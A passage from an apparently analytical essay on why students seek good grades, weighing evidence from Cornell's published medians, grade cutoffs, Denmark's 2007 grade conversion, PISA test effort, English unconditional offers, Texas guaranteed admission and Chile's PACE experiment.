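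Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, an earlier working paper on the same policy, explain the choice with a small model. Two courses, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a line of length 1, and a student's tastes put her somewhere between them. The further a course is from her position, the less it appeals to her. She chooses the course with the higher value of

expected grade − *k* × distance,

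where grades run from 0 to 1 and *k* measures how much her tastes matter.

Suppose *k* is 1 and the student stands 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B. If she knows nothing about grading, she expects the same grade in both and takes B. If she learns that she would get 0.875 in A, the lenient course, and 0.625 in B, then A is worth 0.875 − 0.6 = 0.275 to her and B is worth 0.625 − 0.4 = 0.225, so she switches to A. The best student would get the top grade in either course, so she still chooses by taste. In Bar and Zussman's example, with medians of 0.875 and 0.625, the lenient course's share of students rises from 50% to 65% when everyone knows the medians.

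They tested the model on more than 800,000 course records from Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences, dating from 1990 to 2004. Their main analysis covered courses above the introductory level that the college taught once a year to at least ten students. Before 1998, they found no link between a course's enrolment and its previous median grade. From 1998, courses whose previous median was one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, had 18% more students. In the economics department, the figure was about 45%. The median grades website averaged 103 visits a day when students were signing up for the next semester's courses, and 48 at other times.

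Strong students responded less, as the model predicts. When a course's median rose by a full grade, the share of students with SAT scores of at least 1,450 fell by 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 35%. (The SAT is a standardised test for college admission.)

The results are convincing on the whole, but the effect became too small to detect when Bar and Zussman included small courses and those the college taught every semester, which students often have to take. They also couldn't rule out that some medians were high because the teaching was good. The absence of a link before 1998 isn't strong evidence against Caplan's claim that students have always hunted for easy As. The analysis compares each course with itself over time, so it would miss students crowding into a course that had been known as easy for years.

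Students who wanted a good transcript would move to lenient courses once the medians were public, and so would students who valued As for their own sake. Strong students who could get an A anywhere would not need to move in either case, so their weaker response fits both motives. In Bar and Zussman's model, the grade benefits the student, and the source of the benefit makes no difference. But the results make it unlikely that most of the students who switched wanted an A from a demanding course, whether as proof of ability or as an achievement, because they gave up courses they preferred for easier grades.

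Printing the medians on transcripts offers a better test. An employer who sees an A beside a median of A can discount the grade. A credential-seeker then has less reason to take the easy course, while a student who wants an A regardless of the median has as much reason as before. Bar and Zussman thought the change might weaken or even reverse the move to lenient courses, but their data end four years before the change.

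The Cornell Daily Sun's *University Eliminates Median Grade Reports* (2011) reports that Cornell stopped publishing median grades online in 2011, the year of a resolution before the Faculty Senate with the complaint that students were using the medians to find courses with high grades. The relevant comparison would be between the decade before 2008 and the years from 2008 to 2011, when students could see medians before choosing courses and employers could see them afterwards. Even in those years, students might have kept choosing lenient courses because they doubted that busy employers would look at the medians.

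Some students want employers to have this information. In *A Student's Plea for Grade Transparency* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2024), a computer science student who hoped to go to law school, and knew that a high GPA would help, argued that transparent grades encourage learning. Harvard undergraduates, however, broadly opposed plans to make As scarcer, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In May 2026 the faculty voted for a limit that, according to Fox News, allows As for at most 20% of the students in a course plus four more. In 2024–25, 60% of Harvard's grades were in the A range, so many students stood to lose As. They could object for the sake of their careers or because they like getting As.

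### Working near a cut-off

With letter grades, some points matter far more than others. If an A starts at 90, going from 89 to 90 changes the transcript and going from 84 to 85 doesn't. Students who care about the letter should work hardest when a little more effort might change it, but those who care about learning have no reason to pay attention to the cutoff.

The less luck affects marks, the more a grade boundary concentrates the reward for extra work on students near it. Suppose an A requires 90, and a student's final mark can land anywhere within 3 marks of what she expects, with every result equally likely. If she expects 89, she has a 33% chance of an A, and enough extra work to raise her expected mark by 1 increases that chance to 50%. The same improvement does nothing for a student who expects 85, because her best possible mark would still be 89. If luck could move marks by 15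 in either direction, the improvement would raise either student's chance by only about 3 percentage points.

Oettinger (2002), in *The Effect Of Nonlinear Incentives On Performance*, made predictions along these lines for introductory economics students. If luck doesn't play too large a part, students who care about grades should cluster just above the grade boundaries, because they have little reason to go much further. He also predicted, less confidently, that a student's distance from a boundary before the final exam should affect her score on it, after allowing for her earlier marks.

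Grant and Green (2013), in *Grades as incentives*, tested five predictions about effort and the distribution of course marks around grade boundaries, using a variety of courses at two universities. They rejected all five. Students with the most to gain from extra study did no better on the exam. An earlier version, *The Simple Economics of Thresholds* (Grant and Green, 2009), offered two explanations. Either these incentives have little effect on how hard students work, or students do work harder but the extra work doesn't improve their results.

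If students made an extra effort but it didn't help, we can't infer anything about their motives from the result. If they made no extra effort, that is evidence against their strongly wanting the higher grade, for any reason. A credential-seeker might reasonably not bother. In a degree of 40 equally weighted courses, turning one B into an A raises her GPA by only 0.025, and she may have better uses for her time. A student who wants an A in this course for its own sake would get everything she wants by reaching the cutoff, so her lack of effort would be harder to explain, unless she didn't know how close she was.

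Gray and Bunte's *The Effect of Grades on Student Performance* uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above a midterm grade cut-off with those just below it, as Clark and Martorell did with exit exams. Students who just missed the higher grade did better in the rest of the course than those who just got it. They didn't do so mainly by studying for the final exam. This may be because the result of a single exam is uncertain, and a student who wants to be sure of a better grade can find more reliable ways to earn marks.

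This fits a concern for credentials, since a student with a low midterm grade needs to improve before the final grade goes on her transcript. It also fits wanting a good grade for its own sake. But if students can see their exact marks, and only those marks count towards the final grade, neither motive easily explains why they respond to the letter. A student with 79 and one with 80 need almost the same work to finish with an A, yet the one with a C+ would work harder than the one with a B−. She may feel that the C+ reflects badly on her and want to make up for it, or she may just pay more attention to the letter than to the mark.

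### The Danish recoding

In all of these cases, students learn something from the grade or from the information about courses, but a reform in Denmark lowered some students' averages without telling them anything new about how well they had done. In 2007 the Ministry of Education introduced a new grading scale, partly to align the country's education system with others in Europe, and converted the grades high school students already had. The conversion raised some averages and lowered others.

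Suppose old grades of 8 and 9 both become 7, while a 10 remains a 10. One student has two 9s and another has an 8 and a 10, so both have an average of 9. After the conversion, the first has an average of 7 and the second has 8.5. Their work hasn't changed, but the first student now looks worse to a university that admits people by their averages.

Hvidman and Sievertsen (2021), in *High-Stakes Grades and Student Behavior*, used these differences to see how students respond to a lower average. They studied 26,759 students whose first-year exam grades had been converted, according to the University of Bristol's *Study Reveals How High-Stakes Tests Spur Girls to Study Harder*. Students whose averages fell in the conversion did better in later assessments, and the improvement made them more likely to go to university. Girls responded more strongly than boys. In an earlier draft, Hvidman and Sievertsen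 also reported that students with lowered averages did less paid work while at school, so they seem to have given up some earnings to study.

Students with the kinds of grades that lost value may have been about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers applied the same conversion formula to year groups that the reform hadn't affected, and found no evidence that it predicted how those students did. This makes the Danish study the most persuasive of those on effort. The size of the improvement is less certain. *What can we learn from student-performance measures?* (2025) warns that when researchers measure performance on a scale with few grades, small gains near a boundary look large and gains elsewhere don't show up.

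A wish to learn doesn't explain the improvement, because the conversion lowered students' recorded grades without changing the material or their knowledge of it. A wish for evidence of ability doesn't explain it well either, since a student who knew about the reform had no reason to think she had done worse on her earlier exams, and she might feel that she had already earned her old grades.

A credential-seeker whose grades fell would try to make up the loss. Suppose that 4 of the 12 grades in her average each fall by 1.5, and that she wants to get into a programme that requires her old average. She has lost 6 points in total, so she needs an extra 0.75 on each of the 8 grades still to come. But a student who wanted that average for reasons unrelated to university would work equally hard, as would one who dreaded telling her parents about the lower number.

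The model from the start predicts no change in effort here, because lowering past grades doesn't change what further effort brings. The Danish students behaved more like people with a target, who care most about the next point when they are below that target. Many university programmes set such targets for admission, which makes the credential the more natural explanation. This explanation would be less convincing if students whose lowered averages were still easily high enough for the undemanding programmes they wanted had worked just as hard to recover the lost points.

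## Why do students try less on tests that give them no grade?

The Danish students worked harder to repair grades that could get them into university, but some tests give students no grade to repair or protect. The best known is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run every few years since 2000. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), a guide to the results by the OECD's education director, reports that more than 760,000 fifteen-year-olds in 91 countries and regions took the test in 2025. Newspapers put the results on their front pages and ministers study them closely, but students don't revise for the test and it doesn't affect their grades.

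PISA is a two-hour test of reading, mathematics and science. Different students get different questions, so the OECD can cover a lot of material and estimate how well a whole country does. The OECD's *Annex A8. How much effort did students invest in the PISA test*, a chapter of the 2018 results, describes PISA as a low-stakes test for the individual, because students can refuse to take it without penalty and never learn how they did. The United States has a similar test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The federal government gives it to samples of schoolchildren and publishes results for the country and the states, but not for individual children.

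Students still have some reasons to try. Before PISA begins, an administrator reads them a script saying that their answers will help shape education policy in their country and asking them to "do the very best you can". A student might try because she feels a duty to her school or country, because an adult is watching, or because she finds some of the questions interesting. In the model introduced at the start, *c* and *t* are zero on such a test. The model has no separate terms for duty or politeness, so I include them in *l* along with interest in the task.

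### How hard students say they tried

At the end of the 2018 PISA test, students rated their effort on an "effort thermometer" that ran up to 10. They first imagined a situation in which they would try as hard as they could, which counted as 10. They then marked how hard they had tried on PISA, and how hard they would have tried if the result had counted towards their school marks.

Across OECD countries, students rated their effort on PISA at 8 on average, and the effort they would have made if the test had counted towards their marks at 9. The OECD reports that 68% said they had tried less hard than they would have for marks. If no student reported trying harder on PISA, the one-point average gap comes entirely from this 68%, whose own gap averages about one and a half points. This figure is rough because the OECD rounded both averages.

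The share of students who said they would have tried harder for marks varied widely between countries. It was only 17% in Albania and 27% in Viet Nam, but more than three-quarters in eleven countries. Germany had the highest share, followed by Denmark and Canada, and the eleven also included Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. In most countries, boys reported less effort than girls, both on PISA and on the imaginary test that counted. But a larger share of girls said they would have worked harder for marks, which fits girls' stronger response to the Danish recoding.

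*PISA test effort by local students low*, an article from SSTUWA, a teachers' union in Western Australia, reports that nearly four in five Australian students did not fully try on the 2022 PISA test. The figure comes from unpublished data that the OECD gave to a campaign group, Save Our Schools, in which the share varies widely between countries. The union takes the figure as a sign that students are losing interest in school. That may be right, but the figure counts students who held back slightly together with those who hardly tried.

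According to Schleicher, students across the OECD reported less effort in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. *A PISA puzzle I cannot quite let go of* (Pedro, 2026), a post on a blog about educational research, gives a 2025 average of 7.16 out of 10 across OECD countries, and says that almost three-quarters of students would have tried harder if the test had counted towards their grades. Both figures are second-hand, and Schleicher gives neither. If the 7.16 is right and covers similar countries, reported effort has fallen by at least a third of a point since 2018, because the 2018 average rounds to 8 and so must have been 7.5 or more.

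Grades and credentials can't directly explain this decline, because PISA offered students neither in 2018 or 2025. Something else must have changed, such as how interesting students found the questions, how much they cared about helping with a national study, or how readily they admitted to not trying. The first explanation has some support. Schleicher reports that the share of students who find learning new things boring has risen since 2022 in almost every school system, and that more students say they give up easily.

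Pedro suggests that students' performance may now depend more on how much a task engages them. In 2025 PISA added a test of computational problem solving, in which students experiment with models and programming tools and can change their approach after getting feedback. Students in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, scored 523 on it, against an OECD average of 500, and within the European Union only Estonia did better. Flemish results in the traditional subjects have been declining over the same years that reported effort has fallen internationally. Pedro says the data don't establish a link between engagement and performance, and that Flemish students may simply be good at this kind of problem. But if he is right, *l* varies a lot from one ungraded task to another, and effort on PISA can't serve as a fixed baseline for measuring what grades add.

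### Why a small gap does not mean grades matter little

In 2018, students reported an average effort of 8 out of 10 on PISA, which is a lot for a test that brings them nothing. Their reported effort fell only from 9 to 8, while the imaginary student in the model went from 8 units of effort in an ordinary course to 1 on PISA. Taken literally, the students' answers would mean that grades and everything they lead to account for about a ninth of a student's effort.

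The effort thermometer in PISA records how hard students feel they tried, so a student who marks 8 hasn't necessarily done eight-ninths as much work as one who marks 9. The question also covers only effort during the test, and most of the work for a graded exam comes earlier. Suppose a student revises for 20 hours for a school exam and then works hard throughout the 2 hours it lasts. She doesn't revise for PISA, but works nearly as hard for 2 hours. She might truthfully report a 9 for the exam and an 8 for PISA, although she spent 22 hours on the first and 2 on the second.

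Students also give up unusually little by making an effort in a test room. A student at home can see friends or play games instead of studying, but during PISA she can do little except answer the questions or stare at the screen. In the model, a student's effort doubles if she has to give up half as much for a given amount of effort, so even a small *l* can produce a reasonable effort under supervision. When students have better uses for their energy, they seem to hold back more. In Spain in 2018, some exams were held earlier in the year than usual and overlapped with the end of the PISA testing period. Some students resented the PISA test and did not try their best, and the OECD could not fully ensure that Spain's results were comparable with those of earlier years.

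Students may also exaggerate how much less they try on ungraded tests. The OECD describes a German experiment by Baumert and Demmrich (2001) in which students took a mathematics test based on PISA under one of four conditions. Some took it under the usual PISA conditions, while others expected feedback on how they did, money for doing well, or the result to count towards their grades. Whichever condition they were in, students said they would have tried harder under any of the other three.

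These answers can't all be accurate. Students whose result counted towards their grades said they would have tried harder if it hadn't counted, and students in the ordinary condition said they would have tried harder if it had. The OECD suggests that students understate how hard they tried so they can blame their wrong answers on a lack of effort, which is less embarrassing than a lack of ability. The gap was largest among boys. PISA's question has the same form as the German ones, and some of the 68% who said in 2018 that they would have tried harder for marks were probably making the same excuse.

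If so, the thermometer also picks up students' desire to think well of their own ability, which it wasn't designed to measure. A student who makes excuses to researchers she will never meet, for a result she will never see, has this desire. It has nothing to do with college or employers, and it is present even when there is no grade.

### What students do during the test

Self-reports are unreliable, so researchers also look for signs of low effort in students' behavior. The simplest sign is an answer that comes too quickly for the student to have read the question. Wise and Kong (2005) proposed a measure called response-time effort, the share of questions on which a student spends more than some minimum time. For mathematics and science questions in 2018, the OECD set the minimum at five seconds. A student who spent less than five seconds on 4 of 40 questions would have a response-time effort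 of 90%.

On this measure, students in nearly every country tried. The main exception was Qatar, where students spent less than five seconds each on 8.5% of questions. Even guessing that often wouldn't lower scores much. If a student gets 60% of questions right when she tries and 25% when she guesses at random among four answers, guessing on 8.5% of them lowers her score from 60% to 57%.

Five seconds is a low threshold, though. A student who reads each question without taking it in, thinks about something else for a minute and then guesses still gets a perfect score for response-time effort. Students who are trying can also work fast. In Korea, half the students finished the first hour's section within 33 minutes, compared with 43 minutes on average across the OECD, and Korean students are among the best in the world in all three subjects.

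Another sign is giving the same answer to every question. The 2018 reading test began with 21 or 22 short sentences, and students had to say whether each one made sense ("The red car has a flat tyre") or not ("The window sang the song loudly"). Anyone who reads reasonably well and answers "yes" every time has probably stopped paying attention or misunderstood the instructions. Among students who did well in the next part of the reading test, an average of 0.5% across the OECD answered all "yes" or all "no", compared with nearly 6% in Kazakhstan.

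Students often don't behave the way they say they do. The table shows some of the clearer cases in the OECD's 2018 data where students' behaviour and reports agree or conflict. The Chinese regions are Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which take part in PISA as a group.

| | What students reported | How they behaved |
|---|---|---|
| **Albania** | Average effort of 9; only 17% would have tried harder for marks | More than 2% of strong readers gave the same answer to every sentence |
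| **Denmark** | More than 75% would have tried harder for marks | Among the fewest answers in under five seconds |
| **Four Chinese regions** | Average effort of 9 | No significant fall in accuracy in the second hour |
| **Netherlands** | More than 75% would have tried harder for marks | A fairly marked fall in accuracy in the second hour |

Across countries, students' reported effort had no apparent relation to response times and was only weakly related to the fall in accuracy. The behavioural measures may catch only the most obvious forms of not trying, or Danish and Albanian students who try equally hard may describe their effort differently. Either way, countries can't be ranked on how much their students held back by counting how many say they did.

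Students in 2018 were randomly assigned to take mathematics and science questions in either the first or the second hour. The two groups should know the same amount on average, so a drop in accuracy in the second hour can't be due to knowledge. Borgonovi and Biecek (2016), who developed a measure of this kind, attribute such a drop to effort. In seven places, including Australia, Norway and Chile, the share of correct answers was more than three percentage points lower in the second hour.

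In 2025 the largest differences of this kind were in reading. According to the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*, students who took the reading test in the second hour scored more than 10 points lower, on average across 35 OECD countries, than those who took it in the first. Schleicher's rule of thumb is that 20 points equal about a year of schooling, so by that standard the second-hour group's scores understated their learning by about half a year.

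This is good evidence that scores depend on more than knowledge, but poor evidence about stakes, because students also get tired on tests that count. Suppose effort is twice as burdensome in the second hour as in the first. In the model, the same student's effort then falls by half on both tests, from 1 unit to 0.5 on PISA and from 8 to 4 on a graded exam. To learn about the effect of grades from the second hour, researchers would need to compare the fall on PISA with the fall on an equally long graded exam.

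The newest warning sign is what the OECD calls hasty reading, meaning fast, incorrect answers. Between 2018 and 2025 it nearly doubled, to 9% of responses. *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that the figure for Cyprus was 24.9%, the highest among countries with data. Hasty reading is harder to interpret than response-time effort because it counts only wrong answers, so the figure can rise when students' reading gets worse even if they rush no more than before. Schleicher thinks that skimming social media may have made students less able and less willing to work through long texts. If it has, they would probably skim on a graded exam too, at least some of the time.

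Other measures from 2025 don't show students trying less than before. The fall in reading scores since 2018 was usually larger among students who took reading in the first hour, when they should have been fresh. Countries where students' accuracy dropped most during the 2025 science test had about the same declines over time as countries where it dropped least. The OECD also looked at a questionnaire that includes both "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school", so a student who strongly agrees with every statement is contradicting herself and probably isn't reading. Across 23 OECD countries, the share of students who gave the same answer to every statement was somewhat lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

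Students say they are trying less, and they rush more on reading questions, but they aren't filling in the questionnaire more carelessly, and their performance doesn't drop more towards the end of the test. Lower effort during the test probably explains only part of the fall in reading scores. Schleicher adds that most of the PISA declines followed earlier falls in PIRLS, an international reading test for nine- and ten-year-olds. This is weaker evidence against a decline in effort than it looks, because PIRLS has no consequences for children either.

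### Paying students to try

American researchers have run several experiments to see whether students hold back, giving some of them a reason to try harder. Summing up the results for NAEP and similar tests, the OECD reports that students did worse under the usual conditions than when researchers paid them for good results or told them that the results would count towards their grades. Students can't learn the material in the minutes before a test, so the improvement must come from effort. This is the clearest evidence that low scores on such tests partly reflect students not trying.

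In Germany, however, Baumert and Demmrich found that students tried no harder and did no better when offered money, feedback or a result that counted towards their grades than under ordinary PISA conditions. Yet in the 2018 survey, Germany had the highest share of students who said that marks would have made them try harder. German students may have changed in the seventeen years between the two studies, but the mismatch is another reason to suspect that students overstate what they would do for marks.

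Gneezy and colleagues (2017) offered students in the United States and Shanghai money for their effort on a test like PISA. The American students did better with the money than without it, while the students in Shanghai did equally well either way. In its report on the 2018 PISA test, the OECD called this the only existing study to compare the effect of incentives across countries.

The basic model can't produce this result. If a payment is worth *m* for each unit of effort, every student chooses *e* = *l* + *m* on a test with no grade or consequences, so money should raise effort by the same amount in both countries. The simplest fix is to assume a maximum effort that anyone can make in a test room, say 10 units. A payment that adds 4 then raises an American student with *l* = 5 from 5 to 9, while a student in Shanghai with *l* = 10 is already at the maximum and stays there. PISA data make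 this plausible. Students in the four Chinese regions that include Shanghai gave their effort one of the highest ratings in the world in 2018, and their accuracy didn't fall significantly in the second hour.

The payment may have been too small to matter to students in Shanghai, or they may have tried harder but still been unable to answer the questions they got wrong. Neither would explain why these students also report more effort and maintain their accuracy without payment, so it seems most likely that they were already trying about as hard as they could.

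Why students in Shanghai try their hardest on a test that gives them no grade is less clear. They may feel a duty to their school or city, or respect the adults who ask them to do their best. Years of tests that counted may also have taught them to take every test seriously. They also persist with homework. According to Schleicher, about one in seven students in the four Chinese regions said in 2025 that they quit their homework when it takes too long, compared with about a third across the OECD and close to half in the Netherlands.

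PISA gives no grade, so a student who loves grades for themselves has no more reason to work hard on it than one who wants them for college. The results therefore don't show that students in Shanghai value good grades for their own sake and Americans don't. The difference between the two groups belongs to *l*, as this section uses it. The American result shows that students could have tried harder and that money got them to make some of that extra effort, which would be true of most people doing most things. It doesn't show that American students care about grades only for what they can get in return.

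### What unpaid effort does to the rankings

If students in some countries try harder than in others, the rankings partly reflect effort. Suppose a country would average 511 in science if every student tried, but a tenth of them don't try and each score 100 points lower as a result. Its average falls by 10 points, to 501. In 2025 this was the difference between the United Kingdom, in eighth place, and Switzerland, in fourteenth.

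By the same arithmetic, differences in effort probably can't explain all of the largest gaps. In 2025 the four Chinese regions scored 612 in mathematics, 149 points more than the United States, which scored 463. Even if every American student had lost 100 points by not trying, and every Chinese student had tried, a gap of 49 points would remain. The 100-point loss is an assumption, but it equals five years of schooling by Schleicher's rule of thumb, so the average student's true loss is almost certainly smaller.

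The teachers' union in Western Australia concludes that differences in effort cast doubt on the validity of the rankings. The OECD accepts that countries' scores may reflect motivation as well as knowledge, but doesn't correct for motivation. It describes PISA as a measure of what students actually do when others will see only their group's results, rather than the best they could do. This approach is defensible because adults get no marks for most of the reading and calculating they do. If a country's young people won't make an effort without marks, that is a problem its government should know about.

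The defence works better for some uses of PISA than for others. A minister who wants to know how young people will handle a tax form should count those who don't try. But a minister deciding whether to change how schools teach fractions needs to know whether students understand fractions, and students who hold back only because the test doesn't matter to them will appear not to understand them. The payment experiments suggest that this mistake would be more serious in the United States than in Shanghai.

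### A missing grade and a missing consequence

Low-stakes tests show that some students' effort depends on the stakes. But PISA and NAEP have neither a grade nor the consequences of one (the bottom right corner of the table at the beginning). Telling American students that such a test will count restores both at once, so their better results can't show whether they worked for the grade or its consequences.

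The thermometer also can't show whether students value marks for themselves or for what they lead to. Students rate how hard they would have tried if the result had counted towards their school marks, which affect reports, promotion and sometimes university entry. One student might say she would have tried harder because she hopes to go to medical school, and another because she can't bear to get a low mark. If both marked a 9, the OECD would count them together.

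The experiments with money don't settle the question either. Americans work harder on a test when they are offered money, and also when they are offered a grade. This might suggest that they value grades as credentials, but a student who wanted money for what it buys and a grade for its own sake would also respond to both offers. The comparison would be informative only if researchers found students who responded to just one. If a student ignored the money but worked for the grade, that would at least show that the grade was not just a substitute for a small payment, though she might still want it to help her get into college.

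The condition in these studies closest to a grade without consequences is the German one in which students expected feedback on their performance. Nothing depended on the feedback, so *c* was close to zero, but a student who cared how she did would find out. Students in that group did no better than those under ordinary conditions. If they had done better, they would have been working either for something like a grade in its own right or for what it told them about themselves.

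We can't tell from this experiment whether German students valued a private result, because the students whose results counted towards their grades did no better either. It is hard to believe that they didn't care about their grades. They may all have been near their ceiling, like the students in Shanghai, or may have doubted that the researchers' test would really count. The experiment would be more informative in the United States, where students have held back on tests like NAEP and have responded when researchers gave them a reason to try.

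## What happens to effort once a college place is secured?

Students get no grade for taking PISA. A student who already has a college place is still graded by her teachers, but she has already secured the main benefit good grades could bring her. If she had worked only for the place, we would expect her to do just enough to keep it, whereas a student who cared only about the grades themselves would work as hard as before.

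### Senioritis

Americans call the slump in the last year of high school "senioritis". Students skip classes, hand in less homework and let their grades slip, especially once colleges have accepted them. Admissions Blog mentions the slump in a warning about charts that compare an applicant's GPA with those of past applicants. The charts show final GPAs, which late slumps often lower slightly and sometimes greatly, though the blog gives no figures.

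A small fall in the final GPA can hide a large fall in effort, because the average covers four years. A student who has a 3.8 after seven semesters and earns a 3.0 in the eighth finishes with a 3.7. The last semester's grades would be a better measure if teachers marked as strictly in May as in October. Attendance and hours of study don't depend on the teacher's marking, but attendance doesn't show whether a student is paying attention in class.

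Even a well-measured slump in effort wouldn't show that the college place caused it. Seniors are also older, closer to leaving school and more likely to have jobs. Suppose that attendance among students with a place falls from 95% in the autumn to 90% in the spring, while attendance among classmates who are still waiting to hear falls from 94% to 91%. Since attendance fell 3 points among the students still waiting, 3 of the 5 points lost by those with a place probably have other causes. The remaining 2 might too, since students who get early offers differ from those who don't.

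An offer also rarely makes a place completely safe. American colleges can withdraw offers from students whose grades collapse, and some scholarships require a high GPA at graduation. But administrators at the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M, the state's two flagship universities, have told researchers that they are unlikely to withdraw an offer because of poor grades in the senior year. A student who could keep her place with Cs but still earns As must have another reason, which may be a practical one such as a scholarship.

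### Unconditional offers in England

Most English students who apply to university take three A levels, exams sat at eighteen and graded from A* down to E. They apply months beforehand with grades their teachers predict, and universities usually reply with conditional offers, such as a place if the student gets ABB. An unconditional offer guarantees the place whatever the results. Students generally accept one offer as their "firm" choice and keep another as insurance.

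Unconditional offers used to be rare for eighteen-year-olds. UCAS's *Unconditional offer-making to 18 year olds* (2018), a report by the charity that handles British university applications, counts about 3,000 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2013 and about 68,000 in 2018. Universities were competing for a shrinking number of school-leavers. Some made offers that became unconditional only if the student made that university their firm choice, a practice that the Office for Students, England's university regulator, likened to pressure selling. Unconditional offers have declined since 2020.

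In 2018, according to UCAS, 67% of students holding unconditional offers missed their predicted A levels by two or more grades in total, compared with 56% of those holding conditional offers. Much of the difference between such groups exists before anyone makes an offer. UCAS built a model from the records of more than 720,000 English applicants, using their earlier exam results, predicted grades, backgrounds, and choices of course and university, but not the type of offer they held. The model predicted that 65.7% of students whose firm choice in 2018 was unconditional would miss by two or more grades, against about 52% of those whose firm choice was conditional. The actual figure for the unconditional group was 70.4%, so the type of offer might account for the 4.7-percentage-point difference between the predicted and actual figures, or about 1,015 students out of 21,580.

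UCAS also made a larger estimate, using a model that included the type of offer. Over the six years to 2018, 49.3% of students with conditional firm offers missed by two or more grades. The model implies that 58.9% would have done so if their offers had been unconditional. The smaller estimate is probably too low, because a model that leaves out the type of offer can attribute part of its effect to other factors. For example, if one university makes most of its offers unconditional, the first model may attribute its applicants' lower grades to the kind of people who apply there.

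Predicted grades are a poor benchmark, however, because teachers tend to predict too high. A student with an inflated prediction may be more likely both to get an unconditional offer and to miss her predicted grades. Ofqual's *University admissions and A level attainment in 2017 and 2018* (2024), a study by England's exams regulator, avoids this problem by comparing the grades students actually got. It covers nearly 200,000 students who took three A levels and allows for their earlier exam results, family circumstances, schools and subjects. The table compares the results of students who had unconditional offers with those of students who had none. A difference of 1 means one grade in one of the three subjects.

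| What the student did with the offer | Any unconditional offer | Unconditional from the start | Unconditional only as firm choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turned it down** | +0.40 | +0.14 | +0.50 |
| **Kept it as insurance** | −0.11 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| **Made it her firm choice** | −0.81 | −0.54 | −0.80 |

Students in the sample typically got about BBC. Taken at face value, the first column means that an unconditional firm offer lowers grades by as much as if four in five of the students holding one got BCC instead of BBC.

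Students who turned these offers down did 0.4 of a grade better than students who never had one, which is a reason not to take that finding at face value. Ofqual suggests that they may have worked harder to meet the conditions of another university. But ambitious students may also be more likely to reject a safe offer, and less ambitious ones to accept it. Ofqual found a difference of only 0.02 of a grade between all the students who received some kind of unconditional offer and all those who received none. We would expect this if the offers affected nobody's work and merely sorted students by ambition. The offers could still have reduced effort, though, because universities chose who got them and may have favoured students who would otherwise have done better than average.

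The Office for Students is more confident that unconditional offers do harm. In its statement *Lower A-level grades from unconditional offers lead to higher dropout rates*, its chief executive says the offers can lead students to do worse than predicted. Ofqual doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect, since it couldn't measure students' motivation. Some effect is likely, because UCAS and Ofqual both estimate one in the same direction after allowing for many other factors, but it may be well below 0.8 of a grade.

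Students with unconditional offers had little room to misjudge their chances, because the guarantee was explicit. But the stakes for the two groups differed less than the names of the offers suggest. Some universities promised bursaries to students who accepted an unconditional offer and then got good grades, while a conditional offer could require only three Es from a student predicted three As. Universities also often admit students who fall short. In 2018, students who got into their first choice on a conditional offer had missed their predictions by an average of 1.5 grades. If every conditional offer had been strict and no unconditional offer had come with a bursary, the gap in grades might have been larger.

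The exam records also don't show what students did with any time they saved. In a UCAS survey that Ofqual describes, students with unconditional offers were less likely to feel stressed or worried while waiting for their results. Some may have slept better or seen more of their friends, and valued that more than a grade.

Grades are also a poor measure of how much effort remained, because students learned much of the material before they knew they had a place, and some chose their firm offer after the exams had begun. If a student's final months of revision would normally raise her total by 4 grades, and an unconditional offer lowers it by 0.8, she has lost a fifth of the benefit. If those months would normally raise it by only 1 grade, she has lost most of the benefit, even though her exam results are the same.

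### Guaranteed places in Texas

In Texas, a student's class rank can secure her a college place more than a year before college starts. A 1997 law guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class admission to any public college in the state, including the two flagships. They still had to apply and take an entrance exam, but the score didn't matter. In practice, they found out at the end of junior year, the second-to-last year of high school, that they qualified. Other students didn't hear from colleges until the final term of senior year.

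Economists used records from a large urban school district to compare students who had barely qualified with those who had barely missed out. Students just above and just below the line have similar records and probably similar ambitions, so the comparison avoids most of the sorting that makes the English results hard to interpret. In their senior year, students who had barely qualified earned slightly lower grades and took fewer advanced courses. When the economists kept only students closer to the line, the results looked similar but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

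If advanced courses are harder, students who take fewer of them should get better grades for the same amount of work. These students took fewer and still got slightly worse grades, so their effort probably fell more than their grades did.

We can't be sure, though, that the guarantee made students slacken. Those who narrowly missed it may instead have worked harder to improve their applications, as students in a college course did after narrowly missing a better midterm grade. Either response would show that the prospect of a place affects effort. But we can learn how much students work once their place is secured only if the guarantee made them slacken.

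The average also includes students who had no use for a guaranteed place because they meant to apply to private colleges, leave the state, or perhaps not go to college at all. If a quarter of the students near the cutoff wanted a public college in Texas, and only their senior-year GPAs fell, by 0.2 each, the average fall would be 0.05. The economists couldn't identify in advance which students were interested in college, so the small average effect could hide a large one among those who cared about the guarantee.

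Misjudgement was less of a problem than in most settings, because students who qualified knew it a full year ahead. It's less clear what they did instead of taking advanced courses. A student might have used the free hour for paid work, a sport or an easier course she liked better. If she had taken physics for years to help her application and then switched to art because she preferred it, she would look in these data as if she had stopped trying.

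### The PACE experiment in Chile

Chile's government tested a similar guarantee in a randomised experiment. Its PACE programme offers places at selective colleges to students who finish in the top 15% of their class at schools in poor areas. Without the programme, these students would need a good enough score on a national entrance exam. *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions* (Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, 2026) followed 9,006 students at 128 schools, half of which were chosen at random for PACE in 2016.

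The students learned about the programme as they were starting eleventh grade, too late to switch schools. Their class rank would depend on their grades from ninth to twelfth grade, so half of those grades were already fixed. PACE students could still take the ordinary route into college, and the programme added places without replacing existing ones. Before the experiment, students in the two groups of schools had similar grades, test scores and family incomes. This rules out the sorting by ambition that makes the English results hard to interpret.

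PACE raised the share of students who enrolled at a selective college in the first year by 3 percentage points, from 8.5% in the comparison schools. But towards the end of twelfth grade, students in PACE schools reported about 0.09 of a standard deviation less effort on an index of eight questions. They also scored 0.10 of a standard deviation lower on the researchers' short mathematics test, a useful check on the students' own reports. Tincani and colleagues found no evidence that teachers or schools had changed what they did.

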